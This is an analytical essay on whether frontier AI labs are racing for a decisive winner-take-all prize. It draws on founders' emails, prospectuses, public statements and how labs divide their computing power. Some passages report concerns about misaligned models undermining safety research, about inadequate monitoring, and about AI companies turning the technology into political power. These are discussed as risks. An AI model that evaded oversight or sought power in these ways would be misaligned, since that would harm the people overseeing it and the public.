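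Events in September 2026 made this charge more plausible. Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked Washington for "narrow" antitrust exemptions so that leading companies could coordinate, according to Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request a ruse. Bellamy told NPR, in a report carried by WKAR, that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made much the same complaint. Four consumers have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development.

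A slowdown could therefore profit the leading labs, but this does not prove that they want one for that reason. According to Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness*, Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and said that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. If he is right, their public warnings understate their fear. Amodei has also argued for regulation since 2023, when Anthropic had a much smaller business to protect. The warnings also hurt the labs' business. Townhall, which opposes a slowdown, complains that the warnings have turned people against AI and cites a poll in which 40 percent of Americans expected AI to hurt society.

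Sincere fear is also compatible with ordinary competition. An oil executive can accept that burning oil warms the planet and still keep drilling. A lab can be cautious for ordinary business reasons too. Hindustan Times' *AI wars* interprets Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model in 2026 as an attempt to limit its liability.

The terms a lab wants for a slowdown would be better evidence of its motives than the request itself. A lab seeking protection from competition would want a freeze that preserved its lead and restricted cheap open models. A lab mainly afraid of superintelligence should accept limits on only the most capable systems, even if this let its competitors catch up. But it would also want to restrict open models once they became dangerous, so a demand for such restrictions would not show which motive a lab had.

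### When both motives lead to the same decision

An intermediate position is that sales pay for research into self-improving AI, and the research in turn increases sales. Coding agents are the clearest example. A bank buys one to write its software, and the lab uses the same agent to write and run its experiments. Better experiments produce a better agent, which brings in more money for chips. A chief executive could approve this plan either to reach superintelligence first or to raise next year's revenue.

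Garicano and Saa-Requejo come close to this position when they discuss exceptions to their argument. They treat recursive self-improvement as the extreme case of the learning curve that let Google beat Microsoft in search. They think the mechanism might work in coding, but doubt that it would work where customers keep control of their data, as a machine-tool manufacturer might. Recursive self-improvement, which the race argument depends on, may therefore also be the labs' best hope of escaping commodity competition.

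This is why speed alone cannot reveal the motive. Suppose a lab is considering whether to pay for an extra month's worth of research. Let K be the cost and M the extra profit it expects from selling a better model. W is the value it puts on the decisive prize, and p is how much the research would raise its chance of winning. The research is worth buying when

M + p × W > K

Suppose a research project costs $2 billion and would earn $3 billion in the ordinary market. A lab would fund it whether or not it believed in a winner-take-all prize, so an outsider couldn't infer the lab's belief from that decision. If the project would earn only $0.5 billion, the lab would fund it only if it valued the added chance of winning the prize at more than $1.5 billion. If the project raised that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, the prize would have to be worth more than $1.5 trillion to the lab.

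The useful evidence comes from decisions where serving customers conflicts with speeding up research, such as how a lab divides scarce chips or whether it sells a model it could keep for its own researchers.

| | Racing for a decisive prize | Competing as ordinary companies | Sales and self-improving research feed each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statements** | Private plans describe a point after which rivals cannot catch up. | Private plans are about customers, margins and rival products. Public talk of superintelligence follows the need for money or favourable rules. | Plans describe sales as the way to pay for automated research, and automated research as the way to improve sales. |
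| **Spending** | When chips are short, research gets them even if the lab has to turn away profitable customers. The lab keeps its best model for internal use. | Chips go where the lab expects them to earn the most. It spends heavily on products, sales staff and ties to customers, and releases models when they will sell. | Spending on products and research rises together, especially on coding agents. Research depends on income from customers or on investors who expect that income. |
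| **How long leads last** | Leads in models grow once a lab has automated most of its research. | Leads in models stay short. Lasting advantages come from customers who find it hard to leave. | Leads stay short at first, but a lab with more revenue can buy more research and may eventually pull away. |
| **Safety** | The lab gives up more safety as it nears the prize, even where caution would be more profitable. | Safety depends on liability, regulation and what customers demand. The lab accepts a delay when an accident would cost it more. | Safety work that makes products reliable survives. Work that slows both research and sales is the first to go. |

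## What the labs have said about winning

Lab leaders have talked about winning to one another, to investors, in securities filings and to the public, and each audience gives them a different reason to exaggerate or hold back. Founders arguing over who will be in charge may exaggerate the stakes. Labs can raise more money from investors by describing a bigger prize. Shareholders can sue a company over risks it left out of its prospectus, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of. Chief executives have a reason to hold back in public, because saying they expected to gain power over governments would soon draw a response from those governments.

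A few of the labs' statements describe winning as decisive, more describe a commercial lead that could be lost, and many describe only the fear of what a rival might do.

### The founders' emails

The oldest private evidence is a set of emails among OpenAI's founders, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In May 2015, Sam Altman suggested the project to Musk, writing that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if the company won, given its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

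By September 2017, OpenAI's founders also distrusted one another. They were negotiating over a for-profit company, and according to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares and to be chief executive. Musk wrote that he would have control at first but that this would change quickly. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He reminded Musk that they both feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. In the same message, he asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed themselves.

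These emails are the clearest evidence that founders of the labs believed winning would bring decisive power. Sutskever described the strongest form of the claim, since a dictator needs power over the state, and he had no investors or voters to impress. But he was arguing about control, which gave him a reason to stress the danger of Musk having it. The emails are also old, and the two sides chose which ones to release. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and Sutskever left the company in 2024.

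The lawsuit also made public a diary entry from the same year in which Greg Brockman, another founder, asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. That shows ordinary ambition, since he could have hoped for a billion dollars from any successful technology company.

In May 2026 a California jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, and the questions before the jury did not include whether AGI could make anyone a dictator.

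Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the company's AI teams in a February 2025 memo, obtained by *The New York Times*, that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and that Google could win it if people worked harder, suggesting about 60 hours a week. "Final" implies that no later race would matter much, but managers who want longer hours tend to say such things. Winning could also have meant anything from better products to permanent dominance.

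### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, seven months after the quarrel over control. In it, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

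Companies don't ordinarily promise to help a competitor finish its product, as the Charter does. The promise makes sense if AGI matters far more than market share and a close race would be dangerous whoever won. It doesn't imply that the first builder would win everything, and a company that wanted to win everything for itself would be foolish to make it. The Charter expresses fear of a race and of rivals who would handle it badly.

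OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival qualified. If a competitor said it had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could reply that its own chance was 70 percent, or that the competitor's safety work fell short. Either answer would leave OpenAI free to keep competing.

The case is no longer far-fetched. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* That is close to the Charter's example, although an AI that can do AI research need not match people at everything else. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's leaders have been invoking the arrival of AGI in connection with their own newest model,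 and a lab that believes it is ahead has no reason to stop for a rival.

### What investors heard

At a public event in 2019, Altman was asked how OpenAI would make money. He said that it had no idea yet and would one day ask its AI for a way to earn investors a return. He also said that AGI could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". A light cone is everything that a signal travelling at the speed of light could ever reach. He added that one group of investors should not have all of that value, and OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Very few investments grow a hundredfold, so such a cap would seldom matter at an ordinary company.

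This was a claim that the prize would be decisive, at least economically. Altman had a reason to exaggerate, because OpenAI had almost no product and needed a lot of capital.

Six years later he said something close to the opposite. In a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI published, he announced that the company would drop the cap. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked like there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". Few statements by a lab head count so directly against a winner-take-all prize, and he had earlier taken that possibility seriously. He may have changed his mind, but he also had something to gain from making this argument, because new investors disliked the cap and OpenAI needed state officials to accept its new structure.

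Anthropic made a more specific forecast in a pitch to investors, which TechCrunch reported in April 2023. The company planned to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, partly to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It predicted that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

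The forecast describes a lasting economic lead, which is close to RAND's decisive economic advantage. It doesn't predict power over governments. Anthropic also had an obvious motive for making it, because investors who believed that the leaders of 2025 would be impossible to catch had a reason to invest early.

The lead that Anthropic's pitch described had not appeared by November 2026. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) lists Anthropic among several smaller companies behind Google and OpenAI in 2024. By September 2025 it describes an open contest among five companies, including xAI, which Musk had founded in the same year as the pitch. Anthropic then moved ahead, largely through its early work for business customers, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that the lead "could be fleeting". Anthropic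 struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. By the time it published its prospectus in October, none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed on top for long, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

Anthropic's forecast was about "companies" in the plural, so a small group pulling away from everyone else would have fulfilled it, and the three leading labs of 2026 were all in the business when Anthropic made it. Its "subsequent cycles" have also barely begun, so a lead could still open up in 2027. But according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by TechCentral.ie, models that anyone can download were only about four months behind the paid ones on average, which is too small a gap to put even the leading group out of reach.

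### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its S-1, the form a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public, on 26 October 2026. It warned that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", which is very different from the 2023 pitch. It also told investors that its precautions might let less careful competitors improve their models faster, TechCentral.ie reports. In an earlier draft, Anthropic said that new models bring in usage and revenue, so it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. By that account, Anthropic has a commercial lead that it expects to lose if it stops releasing models.

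This language is also limited evidence of what the labs expect. Almost every company that sells shares warns that competitors may catch up, because the warning protects it if they do. A lab that privately expected to be beyond reach in two years would probably include the same warning. It would also have good reasons not to disclose that expectation, since a company that predicts its own permanent dominance invites antitrust scrutiny.

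Anthropic argued in its draft IPO prospectus that AI would transform the global economy more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). That claim is about AI in general. Electricity changed the world without giving any one company control of it, and investors could accept Anthropic's claim about AI and still doubt that the company would keep the profits.

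Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that AI used at scale could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". Nolan also lists possible nationalization as a political risk. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to be nationalized, so at least in this part of the filing, Anthropic expects governments to remain stronger than it is.

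Anthropic's statements about self-improvement are less routine. It told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could therefore damage the work meant to catch it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes two further worries, both about recursive self-improvement. Models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them and add safeguards.

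The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", his shorthand for recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

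The passages on research support part of this. Anthropic uses its models to build better ones, and more of them each year, and it says it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. Together, these describe a business that depends on automated research. But the reports by Nolan, CBS News and TechCentral.ie quote the company on self-improvement mainly as a source of risk, and on losing to rivals mainly in connection with similar products and the disadvantages of caution. The claim that Anthropic must close the self-improvement loop or lose rests on Mowshowitz's reading. Even if he is right, the plan would fit either a company that needs faster research to keep its customers or one seeking a decisive win.

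"Closing the loop" is also ambiguous. On 2 November Anthropic added a passage to the filing, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) quotes at length in Chinese translation. Anthropic wrote that, based on internal measurements and expectations for its next models, it might soon reach a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-driven acceleration of progress. It had found no current model over that threshold, though it was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that its research had sped up sharply before without its noticing at the time, and that this could happen again.

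In the same passage, Anthropic said it did not expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, as UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* summarizes it. It was also considering a policy change to keep people in control. The amended filing is evidence against Mowshowitz's claim if he means a loop with no people in it. But if he means research that AI does under human supervision, Anthropic has already begun. In September it said that Claude was leading 26 percent of its model research and development under such supervision, according to Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

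The passage in Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than a speech would be that the company thinks automated research is close. Sceptics reply, with some justification, that a prospectus is partly an advertisement and that self-improving AI is exciting to investors. But Anthropic put the passage among its risk factors, where a false statement could get it sued, and added that it might fail to notice the acceleration, which few investors would find reassuring. The passage is not evidence that Anthropic expects to be the only company to automate research.

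According to Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust that the company set up to oversee it. Founders of ordinary technology companies, such as Meta, have kept control in similar ways. The arrangement would matter far more if Anthropic won the kind of power that Sutskever worried about in 2017.

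### OpenAI in public

In a June 2025 essay, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", using the field's word for the period when AI begins to improve itself. He meant that researchers were using AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", according to todayheadline's *AI that can modify and improve its own code is here*. He argued that progress would be much faster if AI could do ten years of research in a year or a month. But he also wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

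In October 2025 he said OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that it might "totally fail". OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first target.

These are claims about how AI will improve. An automated researcher might give OpenAI a lead that kept growing, or every leading lab might build one at about the same time. Altman has not said publicly which he expects. The targets also help to attract investors and researchers. At most, they show that OpenAI is trying to build the automated researcher on which the race argument depends.

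Claims to be close to self-improvement are also hard to compare. The Los Angeles Times points out that some labs use the term for any help AI gives in improving a model, while others use it only when AI does the work without people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the paper that labs had been using one generation of models to write code for the next for years. Under the looser definition, a lab can announce that recursive self-improvement has begun even though its competitors have been doing the same thing for just as long.

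On the day OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning called *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are. In his view, no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki assumes there is a race, but the passages Axios quotes are about losing control of the technology and don't mention a reward for finishing first. His admission that OpenAI's own safety methods were inadequate is more believable than most public statements because the company had little to gain from it.

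Alex Bores, a New York legislator, suggested looking at what companies pay their lobbyists to do. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Lobbying against audits shows that a company wants fewer constraints, which a carmaker would want as well as a lab chasing a decisive prize.

### Anthropic on China and on slowing down

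Anthropic has always had a defensive explanation for building frontier models. Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that its founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first, and that they believed leading on safety required building advanced models as well as studying them. This reasoning doesn't require a prize for winning, only that rivals will build such models anyway.

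Anthropic returns to the idea of a prize for winning when it writes about China. In January 2025 its head, Amodei, argued for limiting sales of advanced chips to China. He wrote that because AI can help to make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". That is the central premise of the race argument, though he put it as a possibility and was writing about a lead held by the United States and its allies.

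Anthropic developed the point in *2028* (2026), a paper that describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Democracies could then secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, the United States does neither, and Chinese labs catch up or take the lead.

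Anthropic expects such a lead to grow in steps. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, which get more out of every chip. As models take over more of the research, each improvement helps produce the next. The company calls the result "a durable lead in AI itself". It also expects a country that leads in AI to pull ahead in semiconductors, biotechnology and military technology.

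Yet Anthropic's paper rejects the idea of a final victory. It says that calling the contest a race can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". A country with slightly worse AI might still come out ahead by adopting it faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. The paper therefore claims that a lead lasts and compounds, which goes beyond a commercial advantage, but not that a single moment decides everything.

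The same reasoning implies that the American lab with the most chips should pull away from the other American labs too, if chips lead to better methods and better methods to a lasting advantage. Anthropic does not draw that conclusion, and had no reason to in a paper written to persuade politicians in Washington, who care more about the Chinese threat than about one Californian company outrunning another. The paper's policies would also hold back Chinese labs that compete with Anthropic on price.

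American officials describe higher stakes than the paper does. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country could not pause because if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about AI risks, Amodei asked who might use powerful AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, but he also listed AI companies and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. So he thinks a lab could turn its technology into political power. He presents this as something to prevent, as Sutskever did in 2017, and Anthropic has no obvious advantage to gain from his raising the subject.

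Anthropic has also called more than once for everyone to slow down. In a June 2026 essay for the company, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development because AI research was heading towards recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares at the time, but Hindustan Times wrote that the company's leaders seemed sincere because they had worried about uncontrolled AI for years.

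Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, made the request more specific. He proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries then cooperate. Anthropic would accept the evaluators even if other labs did not. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it will do the rest only if the whole industry does the same. Anthropic released its next model, Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay.

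That combination fits a defensive racer, as do Amodei's remarks at Davos in January. Hassabis said there that a slower pace would be better for society but would take coordination. Amodei agreed about the pace and said the obstacle was that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology about as fast. If America stopped selling them chips, he said, the question would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

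The answer is revealing because it treats the American race as the easy part. Two people who each expected the winner to rule over the loser would find it hard to trust an agreement. Amodei may trust Hassabis, or he may have been polite because they shared a stage. Coxon's account of Anthropic, where colleagues felt that nobody else would act responsibly, suggests a lower opinion of competitors than Amodei gave in public.

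### Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected the idea of one central superintelligence. In a July 2025 letter he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal one. Others in the industry, he said, wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work. Two months later he said on a podcast that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was building too slowly and being out of position for the most important technology in history. A company that is out of position loses a market but can still buy the technology from somebody else, which it could not count on if it lost a winner-take-all race.

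Zuckerberg also disagreed with the calls to slow down. In September 2026 he implied that labs did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If each lab can safely set its own pace, it loses little by falling a few weeks behind. This view treats the contest as a commercial one, and it is convenient for Meta, which has been trying to catch up and would stay behind in a freeze.

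Google DeepMind's old motto was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. That implies a technology of unlimited value but leaves open who would own it. Hassabis has mostly spoken in public about the risks of hurrying, as when he said at Davos that he wished for a slower pace, and he has not publicly promised Google a decisive prize. Brin sounded much more like he was in a race in his memo to staff, although the two men may simply disagree.

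Musk said he started xAI for a defensive reason. In April 2023 he told an interviewer that he was starting late but would try to offer a third option besides Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft. By December 2025, according to Business Insider, he had told xAI's employees that the company would come out ahead of its competitors if it survived the next two or three years, because it could add computing power faster than they could. He was speaking to staff at a company that was behind and spending heavily, so he had reason to encourage them. The forecast resembles a winner-take-all claim in predicting a short contest and then a victor, but it is too vague to show whether he meant winning a market or something larger.

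Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded with two partners after he left OpenAI, comes closest to pursuing only the winner-take-all prize. At its launch in June 2024, it announced "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and promised to keep its work free of short-term commercial pressure. It had no chatbot to sell and no customers. This strategy is sensible if superintelligence gives its first owner everything, but otherwise the investors have paid for a very long research project without that payoff.

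Sutskever no longer talks as though one company must win. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he saw more value than before in releasing powerful AI gradually, so that people could see what it does. He expected several companies to reach very capable systems and then specialize, with one much better at some complicated area of business, another at a different area and a third at litigation. He had given up the idea of an AGI dictator, or at least no longer treated it as the likely result of competition. He was then running the lab whose plan depends least on there being a market.

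## Where the labs put their money and computing power

A lab's spending is better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are, because a chip used for an experiment cannot serve paying customers at the same time. Any growing lab buys chips, so the most informative cases are those where a lab gave up income to do research or helped a rival in return for income.

Anthropic has disclosed far more than the other labs, thanks to its prospectus. OpenAI has published no audited accounts, so the figures for it come from press reports and outside estimates.

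### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the prospectus. About 83 percent of the 2025 revenue came from usage fees. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.29 billion. American rules require an auditor to check the annual figures in a prospectus, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the figures for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited.

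Anthropic made its first operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business) in the second quarter of 2026. The profit was $974 million, but the company lost $693 million over the half-year. In the third quarter its revenue rose to $16.96 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power booked years ahead, and also to a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme.

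The net loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7 billion, and most of it was an accounting revaluation. Anthropic had raised money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. If an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that can become 100 million shares, and the share price rises from $10 to $60, the note is then worth $6 billion. The company records the extra $5 billion as a loss because the note it owes is worth more, but it has not paid out any cash. Such revaluations made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss, because investors had come to value the company more highly.

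Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in those six months. Mowshowitz calculates that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The headline loss is therefore not evidence that Anthropic is using up its money to reach superintelligence first.

Anthropic's promises to buy computing power are a bigger gamble. Its October prospectus left the total blank. Huxiu added up the main contracts and got more than $530 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* counted more of the deals and got about $800 billion. In November, Anthropic put the total at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. That $70 billion is about a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter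 rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* explains that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recover everything it has committed.

A company would sign such contracts only if it expected AI to become enormously valuable, but it would not have to expect one lab to win for good. Airlines also order aircraft many years before they sell the tickets. The timing of the payments fits an ordinary company slightly better than one racing for a permanent win. Less than a tenth of the money is due in the first year, and the contract with Amazon runs until 2036. A lab that expected somebody to win for good around 2028 would want as many chips as possible before then and would have little use for a contract covering the 2030s. But Anthropic may have had to accept long contracts, because suppliers want them before they build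 data centres.

### What investors are paying for

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion IPO record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. About $79.4 billion of that goes to Anthropic, and the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

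A valuation of $1.5 trillion is very high for a company with Anthropic's revenue, but very low if investors think it will probably win a winner-take-all race. Suppose the prize were worth only one year of the world's output, about $130 trillion. Even if investors thought Anthropic's existing business was worth nothing, the valuation would imply only about a 1 percent chance of winning. Investors may also doubt that a company with that much power would share its winnings with them. But Anthropic's leaders know more about its research than its shareholders do, and they could believe in a prize that the market has not priced in.

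OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, and Saini and Wang of Reuters report that it is expected to list by early 2027. Altman, citing AI safety, said in September that it would not list in 2026. Reports of its revenue differ. Hindustan Times put it at about $40 billion a year, while Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported in late September that it was nearly $70 billion.

### How labs divide their computing power

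Labs use chips for research, training and serving. Research means running experiments, most of them much smaller than a full model, to find out which methods work. Training produces the model, and serving, which the industry calls inference, means running the finished model for users.

*Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates how a lab racing for a decisive prize would divide its computing power. It projects that the leading company of 2027 will use about 35 percent for experiments, 20 percent for generating training data, 5 to 10 percent for running its automated researchers, and only about 20 percent for serving outside customers. An ordinary company, or one whose sales and research support each other, could give the larger share to either research or customers.

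OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented early case. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training and about $2 billion on serving users. The estimate uses press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors that September, so part of it was a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread the cost of research over several years, and it left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

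Only about a tenth of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest paid for experiments, data and unreleased models. A company needs this exploration as much to stay in business as to win everything, because nobody knows in advance which methods will work.

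Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that by 2025 OpenAI was splitting its computing power about evenly between research and running models for users. OpenAI's products had around a billion users by then, and serving them takes chips whether or not they pay.

Anthropic, by contrast, shifted its computing budget toward research. Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier. At least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic still spent 2.3 times as much on serving customers as it had the year before, but its spending on research computing grew about fivefold.

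| | Research, training and internal use | Serving users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 73% | about 27% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 44%, plus free use | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27%, plus free use | Tom's Hardware |
| Leading company in 2027 (forecast) | about 80% | about 20% | AI 2027 |

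Anthropic's division of its computing budget already looks much like the forecast for a company that is automating its research. But two small Chinese companies give research an even larger share. Based on figures Epoch AI collected for 2025, MiniMax spent about 79 percent of its computing budget on research and training in the first nine months, and Z.ai spent about 95 percent in the first half. Both have a small fraction of the leaders' money and would be unlikely to win a race to superintelligence. They have few customers, so nearly all their chips are free for research. A high research share may therefore depend more on a lab's customers than on its beliefs.

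### Research while customers wait

A lab's choices when it runs short of chips are more revealing. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Because it runs its chips as one pool for all purposes, it could have moved some of them from research to the customers it was unable to serve, but it kept about two-thirds of its computing power for itself.

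By keeping this computing power for research, Anthropic clearly passed up billions of dollars in sales. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, moving $1 billion of computing power from research to serving customers would have brought in almost $7 billion more. The true figure would have been lower, because the customers still waiting might have paid less than the others. These lost sales are the closest thing in its accounts to evidence of a lab turning customers away to keep its research going.

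An ordinary company could have made the same choice, though, if the research paid off later. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $30 billion higher than in the same months of 2025, according to figures in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. That is about $7 of extra revenue for each dollar spent on research computing in 2025, which is close to the return from serving customers. The comparison is crude, since Anthropic also hired many more people and had to serve the new customers. Even so, a chief executive who cared only about money would have had a good reason to protect research.

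In the third quarter Anthropic avoided choosing between research and customers by renting the extra $5 billion of chips. That was about half of its spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at nearly $10 billion. Anthropic could have turned more customers away if it cared only about reaching superintelligence, or cut research if it cared only about this year's profit. It paid extra to keep both, as one would expect if it thinks each depends on the other.

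Anthropic's own use of Claude grew even faster than its sales. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it passed what Anthropic pays its staff, excluding share awards. Anthropic values this use at the prices its customers pay, which are far higher than the cost of running the model. But when customers want more than a lab can supply, those prices are a fair guide to the income the lab gives up by using the model itself. Sales and operations teams account for some of this use, and even the research may pay for itself by making the next Claude easier to sell. About 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing went to safety in a sample week in July, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

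Anthropic's spending on selling looks ordinary. It rose about sixteenfold in a year, more than three times as fast as spending on research. *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) puts it at over $3 billion for the first half of 2026, including the cut that cloud companies take for reselling Claude. *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (Hindustan Times) reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in that period. All three also build their own AI models.

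### A lab with nothing to sell

Google and Meta can pay for AI research with advertising revenue, without relying on AI subscriptions, so they could devote most of their chips to superintelligence if they thought it was worth more than everything else they do. They have not come close to doing that. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, slightly fewer than OpenAI, and Meta's superintelligence lab was using about a million. Google and Meta owned many more chips but used them for other products or rented them out. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier labs.

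Even if Google's leaders believe the race is winner-take-all, they have reasons not to shift too much computing power to DeepMind. Search revenue pays for the chips, so depriving Search of computing power would eventually leave the lab with less too. The estimates for both companies are very uncertain because outsiders cannot see how they divide their chips. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

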